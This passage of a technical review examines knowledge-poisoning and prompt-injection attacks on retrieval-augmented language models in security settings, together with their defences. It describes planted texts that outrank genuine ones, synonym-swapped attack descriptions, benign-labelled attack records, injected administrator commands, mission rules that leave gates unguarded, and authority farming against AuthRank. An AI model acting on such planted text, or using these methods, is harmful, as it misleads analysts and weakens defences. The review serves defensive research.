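If the system retrieves 50 texts, five planted ones can make up at most 10% of them. In PoisonedRAG's test on HotpotQA, retrieving 50 texts reduced the attack's success rate from 99% to 41%. But in the TRIS test, which used a different model and also retrieved 50 texts, five planted texts succeeded on 87% of HotpotQA questions when there was no other defence.

Retrieving more texts as a defence assumes that the extra texts contain the right answer. For most questions in the benchmark's original Natural Questions store, only one of the top five texts did, and retrieving more mainly added irrelevant text. Adding correct texts to the store works better, but CorruptRAG withstands this too. In the CorruptRAG paper, the added texts reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69% to 14% (the paper's prose gives 1%), but that of CorruptRAG's first version only from 97% to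 80%. An ATT&CK store may also contain too few correct texts, since the catalogue has one definition for each technique. A team could add procedure examples and its own reviewed notes so that several texts support each correct label.

#### Answering separately and voting

RobustRAG has the model answer from each retrieved text separately and then combines the answers using the keywords they share. A single planted text can therefore influence only one of the separate answers, however persuasive it is. Under certain conditions, the method is provably robust to a limited number of planted texts.

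The vote gives the right answer only if the genuine texts that contain it outnumber the planted ones. Zhang and colleagues checked 50 questions from Natural Questions in a clean store and found that most had fewer than three relevant texts in the top 5, so two or three planted texts could win the vote. In the benchmark, 96% of the retrieved texts were planted, so a plain vote should nearly always have produced the attacker's answer. RobustRAG still halved PoisonedRAG's success rate, which voting alone can't explain.

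Answering from each text separately also works poorly when a question needs facts from two texts. In the TRIS test, a simplified version of RobustRAG reduced the attack's success on HotpotQA to 1%, but it got only 5% of the answers right. That was its strictest setting, and looser ones give more accurate answers but less protection. Technique labelling could have the same problem, because the model would never see two similar definitions side by side.

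#### Clustering

TrustRAG groups the retrieved texts by their embeddings, removes groups whose texts are suspiciously similar, and has the model compare the remaining texts with its own knowledge. It had the best results in the table, but Zhang and colleagues judge its protection partial across all 15 of their datasets.

Clustering assumes that planted texts resemble each other, which is true when an attacker plants five versions of one claim, but a single planted text has no others to cluster with. The 4% in the table doesn't show how TrustRAG handles a single text. CorruptRAG's texts took about 95% of the top 5 in the benchmark, so Zhang and colleagues must have planted several per question, although the attack was designed to use one.

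Bin Munir and colleagues describe TrustRAG differently, as a trust score that reorders the texts, so their version may differ. With its check against the model's own knowledge switched off, it held PoisonedRAG's success rate to 2% on Natural Questions and 11% on HotpotQA, but 20% on MS-MARCO.

#### Layered filtering

TRIS combines three checks. It embeds the retrieved texts again with a different embedding model, sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest. It then discards any text whose first 20 tokens nearly repeat the question, since that is how PoisonedRAG makes its texts rank high. The third check compares each text with the answer a model gives without retrieval. By default, TRIS runs this check only when the other two disagree.

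With 50 retrieved texts and five planted ones per question, the default version reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. It added only about 12 milliseconds per query. Accuracy recovered to within 2 points of the clean system on Natural Questions but stayed 16 points below it on HotpotQA.

Keeping the largest cluster is safe only while most of the retrieved texts are genuine. Five planted texts out of 50 can't form a majority, but in a system that retrieves five, the same texts could fill the largest cluster, and TRIS would discard the genuine ones. The overlap check caught almost nothing when the attacker rephrased the question instead of repeating it, and the attack's success rate on Natural Questions was 32%. Running the third check on every text cut this to 15% and raised accuracy by 18 points,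 but it added 16 to 19 seconds per query. At 16 seconds each, 100,000 log events would take more than 18 days to process one after another. Bin Munir and colleagues didn't test attackers who also know which embedding model the filter uses.

The third check also depends on the model already knowing the answer, but security teams build knowledge bases largely to supply what it doesn't know. To avoid blocking real news, TRIS keeps a contradictory text if it shows evidence of a legitimate update. ToxicRAG imitates such evidence with invented events and endorsements. Lu and colleagues did not test the attack against any defences, so how often it would get through is unknown. If the model doesn't know the answer and the planted text reads like a genuine update, the main remaining clue is where the text came from, which source-based defences try to score.

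## Poisoned attack descriptions in intrusion detection

PoisonedRAG adds false texts to a store without changing the genuine ones. In a security store, an attacker can also rewrite the genuine definitions. A rewritten definition replaces the original, so it doesn't have to outrank it. The damage depends on whether the system uses the store to choose a label or only to explain one.

### Swapping words in the descriptions

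Ikbarieh, Aryal and Gupta (2025), in *RAG-targeted Adversarial Attack on LLM-based Threat Detection and Mitigation Framework*, attacked a system that analyses intrusions on connected devices such as cameras, sensors and factory controllers. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, first labels the network traffic. The system searches its store for a short description of the labelled attack and for the specifications of the device that will run the countermeasures. ChatGPT-5 Thinking receives the label, the traffic measurements and both retrieved texts, and writes an analysis and a list of mitigations.

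The team had no access to ChatGPT's internals, so they used a substitute model to look for effective edits. ChatGPT-5 Instant wrote 30 paraphrases of each of the 18 attack descriptions, and the team trained BERT, a much smaller language model, to name the attack from the text. BERT was right on 97% of the 108 paraphrases held out for testing. TextFooler, an existing attack program, then found the words in each original description that most affected BERT's answer and replaced them with near-synonyms until BERT named the wrong attack. The team overwrote the original descriptions in the store with the edited ones.

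The description of port scanning needed only five replacements, the fewest of any description, before BERT classified it as vulnerability scanning. Three of them changed "port" or "ports" to "interface" or "interfaces". This change introduces a small factual error, although Ikbarieh and colleagues call such edits meaning-preserving. A network interface connects a device to a network, while a port is a numbered channel for one service on the device.

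### Worse advice under the right label

Poisoning a description can't change the label, because the random forest assigns it without using the store, and the prompt then includes it for ChatGPT. A poisoned description can only worsen the explanation or the mitigations. A wrong label can hide an intrusion altogether, while a poor explanation slows the analyst down but doesn't stop her from getting the alert. A poor mitigation can leave the device exposed even if the alert and the label were right.

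In the study, ChatGPT wrote an analysis and suggested mitigations for each of 28 attack classes from two public collections of device traffic, once with the original attack description and once with the altered one. The researchers and eight language models scored both answers on a ten-point scale from an earlier paper on the same system, Ikbarieh, Gupta and Mahalal's *LLM-based Multi-class Attack Analysis and Mitigation Framework in IoT/IIoT Networks* (2025). The scale gives up to three points for the analysis, three for the mitigations, two for technical depth, and two for clarity and justification.

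| Dataset | Scored by | Before | After | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoTset | Language models | 9.85 | 9.23 | 0.62 |
| Edge-IIoTset | Researchers | 9.73 | 8.69 | 1.04 |
| CICIoT2023 | Language models | 9.69 | 8.62 | 1.07 |
| CICIoT2023 | Researchers | 9.67 | 8.43 | 1.24 |

For port scanning, the researchers' score fell from 10 to 8. The second answer still described a scan, recommended sensible firewall rules, and contained no dangerous advice. But it discussed exposed interfaces, left out a specialised port-scan detector, and lacked complete configuration code for some measures. The published averages combine all four criteria, so they don't show how much of the drop comes from the mitigations.

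Part of the drop may be unrelated to the attack. The instructions for the judge models always put the answer from before the attack first, and language models that compare two answers can favour one position. ChatGPT also gives different answers to the same prompt, but the paper reports no comparison of two runs with the original description. An even better control would have been to put one of the 30 harmless paraphrases the team already had in the store and measure how far the score fell. Without that test, it is unclear whether the edits that fooled BERT hurt ChatGPT more than ordinary rewording would.

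### Attack records with a benign label

In RAG-IDS, an experimental intrusion detector, the language model itself chooses the label, using retrieved examples. In *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026) filled its store with 2,000 labelled network flows, 200 for each of ten classes (benign traffic and nine kinds of attack). A flow summarises one connection with figures such as its duration and number of packets. A program writes each new flow as a line of 17 values, retrieves the five most similar records, and asks Mistral 7B, a small open model, to choose one of the ten labels.

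To poison this store, the team copied attack records, relabeled the copies as benign, and added them. The copies keep the original numbers, so they rank high whenever similar attack traffic arrives. Mistral then receives an example that closely resembles the new flow but is labeled benign. The planted record meets both of PoisonedRAG's conditions without containing a false sentence.

The defence has three parts, and each gives suspicious records a penalty:

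- The trust score penalises records whose similarity to the query is below 0.40. It can't catch the planted records, which are very similar to the query.
- The consistency check compares a record's embedding with the average embedding of each class. A relabelled attack should be closer to the average of its real class than to the benign average.
- The prompt sanitizer looks for wording typical of injected commands. Despite its name, it never edits or removes any text.

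The system then reranks the records by

score = retrieval score − 0.3 × (s₁ + s₂ + s₃)

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the three penalties. A suspicious record stays in the store but moves down the list. The team chose demotion because an earlier version of the defence, which filtered more aggressively, had removed genuine records of rare attacks.

They tested the system on 499 flows, with about 50 from each class, and repeated the test three times. The F1 scores below are averages over the ten classes. A poisoning rate of 1% means 20 planted records, and 30% means 600.

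| Poisoning rate | F1, no defence | F1, defence | False positives, no defence | False positives, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.270 | 0.274 | 7.5% | 7.5% (one run) |
| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 | 7.6% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 | 7.7% | 7.8% |
| 20% | 0.201 | 0.186 | 8.0% | 8.1% |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 | 8.3% | 8.4% |

### A defence that doesn't raise the score

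At poisoning rates of 5% and above, the system did no better with the defence than without it, and from 10% it did slightly worse. The paper's abstract makes the defence look better because it compares the defended system with the clean one. It says the defence "recovers" 57% of the clean score at the highest poisoning rate, but the undefended system scored 0.167 against a clean score of 0.270, or 62%.

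The team also tested each part of the defence alone. The trust score changed nothing, and the sanitizer changed very little. The full defence lowered F1 from 0.222 to 0.210 at 10% poisoning and from 0.170 to 0.153 at 30%, and the consistency check caused nearly all of this drop. Apurba and colleagues suggest that demoting records also pushes useful genuine ones out of the top five. They calculated the class averages before poisoning the store, so a defender who started with a compromised store could do even worse. A simple filter that discarded records below a similarity threshold did worse than both the full defence and no defence, with an F1 of 0.136 at the highest poisoning rate.

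The paper pools all ten classes to calculate its false-positive rate, so the rate doesn't measure false alarms in the usual sense of benign flows labelled as attacks. Each flow has nine possible wrong labels, so a wrong answer counts as one false positive out of nine chances. A rate of 7.5% therefore means that about 67% of the answers (9 × 7.5%) were wrong before any poisoning. Relabelled records should mostly cause missed attacks, but the paper doesn't give the share of attack flows that the system labelled benign, so the success rate of the poisoning is unknown.

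A detector this weak is a poor guide to how a good one would respond to poisoning. On the same 499 flows, XGBoost, a conventional classifier, had an F1 score of 0.678. In a separate test of 200 flows, the search returned a record of the right class among its five results 19% of the time. Five random records, each with a 10% chance of being the right class, would include it about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). The top result was right 17.5% of the time, so the other four rarely added a new class, and many were probably near-copies of the first.

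The defence took only about 5 milliseconds per flow, but the whole system took 1.9 seconds, nearly all of it for Mistral's answer. One machine labelling flows one at a time could process about 45,000 a day, while a large company's network produces millions. Apurba and colleagues recommend running RAG-IDS behind a faster conventional classifier.

### One planted record, one injected command

Adding only one or two relabelled records did not change the F1 score. Apurba and colleagues explain that the genuine records around a planted one dilute its influence. A simpler explanation is that a single record resembles few of the 499 test flows, so it seldom reached the prompt. An attacker, who cares mainly about his own traffic, could record his attack in advance, plant copies of it with a benign label, and then repeat the attack. Testing this would require measuring success only on flows that resemble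 the planted ones.

The team did control what reached the prompt when they tested prompt injection. They added one of five kinds of command, such as a claim that an administrator had cleared the traffic, to a retrieved record. The command changed the label in 0.6% to 2.4% of cases when the prompt also contained four clean records, and in 35% to 55% when the injected record was the only one. Retrieving several records gave far more protection than the defence did. The defence had no effect with only one record because there was nothing to rerank.

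With five records, the defence made results worse for three of the five commands. The command that claimed an administrator's authority lowered F1 from 0.270 to 0.240, and the defence lowered it further to 0.161. Apurba and colleagues attribute this to the reordering of the genuine records. Deleting only the injected sentence from the record might avoid the problem, but they didn't test this.

Neighbouring records may not protect against better-written attacks. CorruptRAG's text discredits the genuine texts beside it, whereas these commands contained nothing to discredit the other four records.

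### Rules that match almost any command

An attacker who can't predict the query can try to write a text that suits many queries. Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues tested this in *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026), using a simulated military system with six drones and ground robots guarding several gates. Its store holds 60 mission rules, 20 each on workflow, rules of engagement and the machines' capabilities. When an operator gives a command, the system retrieves the three closest rules, and Llama 3.2 assigns actions to the machines.

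The planted rules aim for the average embedding of the commands that operators are likely to give:

ē = (φ(q₁) + φ(q₂) + … + φ(qₙ)) / n

Here φ(qᵢ) is the embedding of one command. Each rule includes every type of machine and common words about gates and patrols, so that its embedding is close to this average. It then tells all the machines to gather at one gate, which would leave the other gates unguarded.

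One planted rule reached the top three for 17 of the 20 test commands. It ranked third for a report of an unknown vehicle and first for a general order to secure the gates, where its similarity was 0.844 against 0.832 for the best genuine rule. With five planted rules, planted text filled an average of 2.65 of the three places, and adding more brought little further gain.

The narrow subject made this easier. Nearly every command concerns gates and robots, so a rule full of those words resembles most commands. ATT&CK covers topics from deceptive emails to memory dumping, so a single text would be very unlikely to rank high for all of them.

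Solanki and colleagues call the result "85% LLM context corruption" and count a mission as failed if any planted rule reaches the prompt. A mission can count as failed even if the decision doesn't change, because Llama could ignore the planted rule or follow the two genuine ones. PoisonedRAG's bare copies of the question also filled the prompt, but hardly ever produced the attacker's answer. The planted mission rules contain harmful instructions, so they would probably succeed much more often. But the study doesn't report how often the machines left a gate unguarded, so 85% is only an upper limit on how often this attack could have changed the decision on these commands.

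The defence, CLD-KB, uses two detectors. One learns a boundary around the embeddings of the 60 genuine rules. The other compares a rule's distances from the three categories. A genuine rule lies closer to others in its own category than to the rest, while a planted rule with vocabulary from all three is about equally far from each. The system checks ten candidates, forwards the first three that neither detector flags, and permanently deletes the flagged ones. It caught all 24 planted rules without flagging a genuine one, and added about 7 milliseconds per mission.

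These perfect scores come from a favourable test. The team set the second detector's threshold in the gap they had observed between genuine and planted rules, and they counted false alarms on the same 60 rules they had used to train the first. The second detector would probably miss a planted rule that used the vocabulary of only one category. Solanki and colleagues expect the first detector to catch such a rule but leave testing this to future work. The method would also transfer badly to ATT&CK, where a genuine technique can belong to several tactics. The check could flag such a technique for being close to all of its tactics and permanently delete it.

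### The access each attack needs

| Attack | Change to the store | What the attacker needs to know | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered descriptions | Rewrites existing entries | The text of the entries | Quality of explanation and mitigations |
| Relabelled flows | Adds records | Examples of attack traffic and the record format | F1 score of the labels |
| Commands in flow records | Adds text to a retrieved record | No details of the model | Changed labels |
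| Mission rules | Adds rules | The embedding model, the categories and the usual vocabulary | Planted rule in the prompt |

Rewriting entries takes the most access and had the smallest measured effect. An attacker who can overwrite a definition could also replace it with a false one, so swapping synonyms makes sense mainly when the attacker expects a person to read the text. Adding records takes less access, because an automated feed or a shared repository may accept them. The largest attack on RAG-IDS required 600 records, which a team would probably notice, while the mission-rule attack required one.

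### What integrity controls would stop

In the mission-rule study, the system decided whether a mission had failed by comparing the retrieved rules with a clean copy of the 60 rules and treating any rule missing from that copy as planted. This check is simpler than either of the study's detectors, and a team with a clean copy could use it to block every planted rule, however well the attacker had worded it.

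MITRE distributes ATT&CK as data files, which give a team a clean copy to compare with its own. The usual method is to compare digests, which are short fingerprints calculated from the whole file. Changing "port" to "interface" in one description gives a completely different digest. According to GitHub's *Releases now expose digests for release assets* (2025), the site calculates a digest for each file uploaded with a release, and the digest can't change afterwards. Tessl's *Version Management and Data Download*, a third-party guide to MITRE's Python library for ATT&CK, describes a download function that rejects a file if its digest differs from the expected one.

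A digest shows that a file matches a known version, and a digital signature also shows who published it. Teams need to check what a signature covers. For example, the signed records of origin for MITRE's Python library cover the library's code but not the text of the catalogue. ATT&CK's newer data format has a field for the person or organisation behind the current version of each entry. This helps trace where an entry came from, but an attacker who can edit the entry can leave MITRE's name in the field.

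Version pinning means loading one named release instead of the newest one. It keeps unexpected changes out of the store until somebody has compared the two versions. The pin should include the minor number, as in 18.1, because minor releases correct typos and data, according to MITRE's *Version History*. MITRE also keeps old versions of the site online, so a team can check an old definition years later. However, a pinned store goes out of date, and a team that had stayed on version 18.1 would still be using the tactic Defense Evasion.

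Checking the download doesn't protect the vector store built from it. An intruder with write access to the store could edit its chunks without touching the verified file. A team can guard against this by regularly rebuilding the store from the file, or by keeping a digest of each chunk and checking it before the text enters a prompt. The digest has to cover the label as well as the text, since the attack on RAG-IDS changed only labels. Restricting write access reduces the number of people who could make such edits. The account that answers queries needs only read access, and a second person can approve each new release before a separate account loads it.

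With these controls, a store that contained only ATT&CK would be safe from synonym swaps, added entries and attached commands, unless the attacker had also compromised MITRE's publishing process or the team's approval process. But the stores in the studies weren't copies of a catalogue. The device-security team compiled its descriptions from research papers and documents from the US standards agency NIST, so no publisher offers a digest for the collection. The team could approve and sign a version itself, and the owner of the mission rules could do the same.

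RAG-IDS is harder to protect because its store of network flows has to grow as new attacks appear. A signature on a new record identifies who submitted it, but the label can still be wrong. Signed reports in open threat feeds may likewise contain false claims.

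## False threat reports and scoring the credibility of sources

Security teams collect open threat intelligence, such as blog posts, forum threads and free data feeds, partly because it can arrive before official reports. *False Alarms, Real Damage* (Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira, 2025) cites earlier work that found security-related tweets posted up to 148 days before the US National Vulnerability Database disclosed the flaws. A team loses that lead if it accepts only official sources, but accepting every source lets attackers write part of its knowledge base.

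### Why open threat intelligence is exposed

Anyone can publish a threat report. *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (Ranade, Piplai and colleagues, 2021) describes a campaign that Google discovered in January 2021, in which government-backed hackers targeted security researchers with fake accounts and blog posts about software exploits. Criminals also announce data breaches that never happened, and Shafee and colleagues note that news sites and threat feeds sometimes repeat these claims before anyone verifies them. Organisations rarely disclose that someone has deliberately poisoned their threat intelligence, so it's hard to say how often this happens.

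False claims about new threats are also hard to check. If a post falsely claims that a domain registered yesterday is harmless, the store probably contains nothing else about that domain, whereas thousands of texts contradict a post that gets the capital of Germany wrong. Most of the content-based defences tested against PoisonedRAG need other texts on the subject, or a model that can already answer correctly without retrieval.

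The style of threat reports is also easy to copy, because they are full of product names, version numbers and CVE IDs in predictable places. A small language model could already imitate it in 2021.

### Ten professionals and 560 judgements

Ranade and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with only 117 million parameters on 1,000 security news articles, 16,000 CVE records and 500 reports on hacking groups. They gave it the first sentence of a genuine text, and it generated the rest. One output described APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored group, as a Russian group based in Moscow.

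Ten security professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, each labelled 56 texts as true or fake. Half of the texts were genuine. The participants couldn't use search engines.

| Text | Judged true | Judged fake |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 206 | 74 |
| Machine-written | 220 | 60 |

They were right in (206 + 60)/560 = 47.5% of cases, slightly worse than guessing. (The paper's text gives 36.8%, which doesn't match its table.) They also judged 76% of all the texts true, so the result partly reflects a tendency to believe anything that reads like a report. The fakes they caught tended to have more language errors, a clue that is probably much less useful with newer models.

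The team also fed a fake report about the SolarWinds hack, a major breach of a software supplier, to a program that extracts facts from reports and saves them in a database. When they searched the database for the attackers' methods, it returned two genuine methods and two from the fake report, with nothing to tell them apart.

More recent work suggests that people haven't got better at spotting false threat reports. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-generated misinformation be detected*, tested people and conventional text classifiers on generated threat intelligence. According to the summary by Jia, Ramesh and colleagues in *AuthRank* (2025), Huang's team concluded that people can't distinguish generated material from genuine material, whatever their background, and that detection needs several steps.

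### A classifier that checks only the subject

Teams often run incoming text through a classifier before it reaches an analyst or a store. To test such classifiers, Shafee and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 11,074 genuine security tweets to be about something else while still looking like security tweets. Each rewrite kept the three words from the original tweet that mattered most to a model trained on security text. In the paper's example, "RCE", which normally stands for remote code execution, becomes the name of a harmless configuration module.

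Three analysts reviewed 11,074 fake texts and removed 1,340 that didn't look like security content. They knew the texts were fake, so their approval of the other 9,734 doesn't show that those texts would have fooled them. A specialised neural network classified 97% of the approved texts as security-related, compared with 75% for GPT-4o and 68% for GPT-5 mini. The rates were similar for longer excerpts based on threat reports.

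The classifiers behind these figures had to decide whether a text was about security, not whether it was true. A false threat report is still about security, so even a perfect classifier of this kind would accept it. In another of the paper's tests, the team swapped the names of products, organisations and vulnerabilities in genuine tweets for other names of the same type, which would make most of the statements false. The specialised classifier accepted 82% of the 23,547 results, and the team counted these as correct because the texts were still on topic.

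In *An Educational and Validation Tool for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Janku, Xiao and Caris see a notable gap in research on detecting fabricated reports. *GLM-Based Fake Cybersecurity Threat Intelligence Detection Models and Algorithms* (2025) is one attempt to fill it. But a detector that recognises machine writing can't determine whether a report is true, because attackers can write false reports themselves, and honest organisations such as the CWE Program use language models for drafting.

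### A blog post published before the attack

Jia and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin score the source instead. Their system, AuthRank, gives each text an authority score from 0 to 1, based mainly on how much other texts in the store build on it.

In one test, an attacker sets up a domain for a future malware campaign, with a name that suggests Windows security updates. Before using it, he publishes a blog post in which a made-up security company reports that it has investigated the domain and found it harmless. The post advises readers to suppress alerts about the domain and claims that none of the scanners on VirusTotal, a service that checks files and web addresses, flags it. That claim could well be true, because the attacker hasn't used the domain yet.

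An analyst then asks the system about the domain.

| | Without AuthRank | With AuthRank |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked text | Attacker's post | A genuine text |
| Similarity to the question | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Authority score | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Model's answer | Benign | Doesn't know |

Without the credibility score, the model's explanation was that three statements "collectively indicate" that the domain is benign. All three came from one false post that the system had split into chunks, so they looked like independent sources.

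With the score, a genuine text came first, although the store had no genuine information about the domain. The model correctly replied that it didn't know, because the most relevant texts had low authority. The analyst would keep treating the domain as unknown, and her alerts would stay on.

### How AuthRank computes the score

The system first builds a network of links between texts. Threat reports seldom cite each other formally, and a report may cite an earlier one to refute it, so AuthRank infers citations instead. A language model, Gemma 2 27B, compares the claims and keywords of two texts and rates from 0 to 1 how far the later one continues the earlier one. This rating is the weight of the link from the later text to the earlier one. To save time, the model compares only pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5, but the first run can still take a few hours.

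PageRank, the formula that Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them, then turns the network into scores:

α(dᵢ) = (1 − β)/n + β × Σⱼ (wⱼᵢ / Σₖ wⱼₖ) × α(dⱼ)

Here α(dᵢ) is the authority of text i, n is the number of texts, β is 0.85, and wⱼᵢ is the weight of the link from text j to text i. The outer sum covers every text that links to text i. The fraction is the share of text j's outgoing link weight that goes to text i. A text gains authority when later texts build on it, and gains more if those texts have authority. The authority of a text with no incoming links is just the first term.

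Next comes time decay, which lowers the scores of old texts:

α′(d) = α(d) × max(0, 1 − λ(t − r)) for t > r

The age t is in months, and r is the period during which a text keeps its full score. Jia and colleagues set λ to 0.01, so a text loses 1% of its original authority each month after r and has none left after 100 such months.

The system then adds author credibility, γ(d), which can help a new text by a known author. An author's credibility is the average α′ of their earlier texts, and a text with several authors gets the average of theirs. The final score rescales the total, s = α′ + γ, to run from 0 to 1:

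R = (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)

When a question arrives, the system retrieves the 2k most similar texts instead of k. It reorders them by R, keeps the top k, and gives the model each text's score and an instruction to prefer texts with high authority. Jia and colleagues decided against combining similarity and authority in one weighted score, because a famous source could then displace a less famous one that answers the question better.

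A small invented store shows how the formula scores new texts. Text A is an older report. Text B builds on A, and the newer text C builds on both, with a weight of 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B. P is a planted post, and G is a genuine first report of a new threat. All five are recent enough to avoid decay, and the table leaves out author credibility.

| Text | Incoming links | Authority α | Final score R |
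|---|---|---|---|
| A, old report | From B and C | 0.079 | 1.00 |
| B, follow-up | From C | 0.040 | 0.21 |
| C, newest follow-up | None | 0.030 | 0.00 |
| P, planted post | None | 0.030 | 0.00 |
| G, genuine first report | None | 0.030 | 0.00 |

The first term is 0.15/5 = 0.03 for every text. C sends 0.9/1.5 = 60% of its authority of 0.03 to A, and B sends A all of its 0.0402, so A's authority is 0.03 + 0.85 × (0.6 × 0.03 + 0.0402) ≈ 0.079.

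P and G have the same score because links run only from later texts to earlier ones, and no text has followed either of them yet. If G's author had also written A and nothing else, author credibility would add 0.079 to G's total, putting it far above P, but an unknown author would not get this increase.

### Tests on MS-MARCO and five questions about hacking groups

Jia and colleagues first tried AuthRank on the web questions of MS-MARCO, planting one to five false texts from PoisonedRAG per question. AuthRank raised accuracy by about 10 to 15% in most cases. MS-MARCO has no authors or dates, so this tested PageRank without the two additions. The paper doesn't explain how the system decided which of two undated texts came later, although the direction of every link depends on it.

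For the security tests, the team built a store of about 300 excerpts from security companies' reports, news stories and Wikipedia. They wrote five questions about well-known hacking groups and planted ten false chunks for each question.

| Group and question | Planted answer | Best genuine source | Best planted score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cozy Bear: which country? | China | Wikipedia (0.92) | 0.31 | Correct (Russia) |
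| Fancy Bear: what kind of organisation? | Independent firm | CrowdStrike blog (0.87) | 0.29 | Correct (state-sponsored) |
| Lazarus Group: which targets? | Education and open-source software | Wikipedia (0.85) | 0.33 | Correct (finance and cryptocurrency) |
| Scattered Spider: what purpose? | Corporate security testing | None retrieved | 0.22 | No answer |
| Scattered Spider: what does the name mean? | A desert spider | Cyware blog (0.94) | 0.25 | Correct (a criminal group) |

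The paper doesn't report how the model answered these questions without AuthRank, so it is unclear how much AuthRank contributed to the four correct answers out of five. The model may have known from training that Cozy Bear is Russian, and might have said so despite the planted texts. The questions are also easy cases for a score based on support, since journalists and security companies have written about all four groups for years.

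In the fourth test, the search returned only planted texts. Reordering couldn't help, because AuthRank only chooses among the 2k texts that similarity has already selected. The model refused to answer, which is much better than repeating the lie. But the store also held genuine material on Scattered Spider, as the fifth test shows. An attacker who can't make the system repeat a lie may still be able to keep it from answering correctly, which may be enough for someone who wants to slow down an investigation.

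### The cost for genuine first reports

When a threat is new, AuthRank protects the team from false reports by discounting every lone report from an unknown author, including true ones. An independent researcher might have found the malware domain first and published a warning. If nobody had built on her post yet and she had no other texts in the store, it would probably have scored about as low as the attacker's, and the model would again have answered that it didn't know.

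Jia and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, since first reports are often the most valuable ones in threat intelligence. They didn't measure the false-suppression rate, the share of genuine new reports that the system disregards. A team could estimate it from its own archive by picking old first reports that later proved right, cutting the store back to the day each one appeared, and asking the questions an analyst would have asked that day. Without that figure, it's hard to say whether AuthRank would do a working security team more good than harm. The problem is likely to be worst for newly disclosed vulnerabilities, where one write-up may be the only evidence.

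A system could reduce this drawback by treating warnings and reassurances differently. Acting on a false warning usually wastes some of an analyst's time, while acting on a false reassurance can let an intruder in. The system could require a high-authority source for any claim that something is harmless, but pass on low-authority warnings marked as unconfirmed. This rule would have blocked the attacker's post and let the researcher's through. It would also encourage attackers to flood the team with false warnings, which Shafee and colleagues describe as a way to exhaust analysts and hide a real attack. None of these studies tested such a rule.

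### Attackers who know about the score

AuthRank's tests assume an attacker who tries to get his text retrieved but doesn't know that the system also scores authority. An attacker who did know could publish under a respected author's name, or plant later texts that build on his first one. Jia and colleagues call the second method authority farming.

The formula gives an idea of how cheap this could be. If m later texts link only to the planted one and have no incoming links themselves, its authority is

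α = (1 + 0.85m) × (1 − β)/n

In the invented store, A's authority is about 2.65 times the minimum. Two supporting texts would raise P to 1 + 0.85 × 2 = 2.7 times the minimum, just above A. A report that many others build on would be much harder to overtake. But a new threat has no such report, so a few planted texts might be enough when the team has the least to compare them with.

The published scores also give some evidence for this. The lone blog post scored 0.05, while the best of the ten planted chunks in the other tests scored between 0.22 and 0.33, above the 0.21 of the genuine text that came first in the domain test. Those chunks may have scored higher partly because they supported each other. If the attacker had published several posts about his domain, the reordering might well have moved one of them back to first place. The model could still have refused to answer, as it did when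 it received only planted texts.

Jia and colleagues suggest starting from a small set of verified authors, or requiring several authors to agree. Starting from verified authors would make farming harder, since an attacker's texts would gain little by supporting each other. But both measures would make it harder for an unknown researcher's first report to count.

### RAG-H checks reports before they enter the store

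AuthRank lets every text into the store and assesses it later. *RAG-H* (Ceraku, 2026) adds a check at entry. The system verifies any digital signature, looks for missing fields, malformed data and injected commands, and considers the source's reputation. It combines the results into a trust score, then rejects documents with low scores and admits those with medium scores under a low-confidence label. Labeling first reports this way could work better than rejecting them, as long as an unknown author can get a medium score.

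Retrieval then works much as in AuthRank, which Ceraku cites under its earlier title, RAGRank. One addition is that a source gains or loses reputation as analysts confirm or reject its reports. Before the model reads the texts, a program deletes lines that look like injected commands. If the overall trust score is too low or the texts contradict each other, the system passes the case to an analyst.

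Ceraku tested RAG-H with GPT-4o-mini on 300 documents, 90 of them poisoned, and 100 generated questions. The defence lowered the median share of poisoned texts among the five retrieved from about 0.6 to about 0.4, or from three texts to two in a typical prompt. That is still higher than the 30% expected from picking documents at random from the full collection, so the entry check can't have kept out most of the poison. In PoisonedRAG's tests, two planted texts out of five were enough to decide most of the answers. The systems and texts were different, but a reduction from three to two is unlikely to be enough protection by itself.

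Accuracy was also lower with the defence than without it, on both the clean and the poisoned collection. Ceraku attributes this to deliberate caution, because the scoring counts a refusal as a wrong answer. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't report refusals and wrong answers separately, so readers can't tell how many false answers the caution prevented. The paper also concludes that the checks at entry and retrieval together do most to reduce what it calls the Poison Impact Rate, but it gives no figures for that rate and doesn't test the layers one at a time.

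RAG-H responded faster than the undefended system because a refusal is shorter than an answer. The measured time ends when the system hands the case to an analyst, so it excludes the analyst's time. Ceraku reports that a substantial share of questions went to analysts, even on the clean collection. Ceraku simulated the analysts' feedback, so it is still unknown how much work RAG-H would create for real analysts.

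## Poisoned write-ups and AI security agents

A security agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out security tasks, such as analysing a vulnerability. A false threat report misleads an analyst, who then decides what to do, but an agent can act on the false text directly. If a company uses an agent to test its servers, a false write-up might lead the agent to abandon an attack that would have worked, and the company would conclude that a dangerous flaw is harmless. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) planted one false write-up per task and checked whether the agent's plan came to depend on it.

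### Why agents read write-ups

A write-up explains how someone solved a security puzzle or exploited a known flaw. Many come from capture-the-flag competitions, where players break into deliberately vulnerable programs to find a hidden string, the flag. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) reports that, in a test, including write-ups in the prompt as hints helped models find more promising approaches. *CRAKEN* (2025) describes a system in which a planning agent hands tasks to other agents, and a retriever adds hints from a security knowledge base at each handover.

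*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) analyses automated penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). By default, one agent it covers runs all its stored exploit templates on every page it probes. If an attacker planted a template in that store, the agent could run it without the model ever assessing it.

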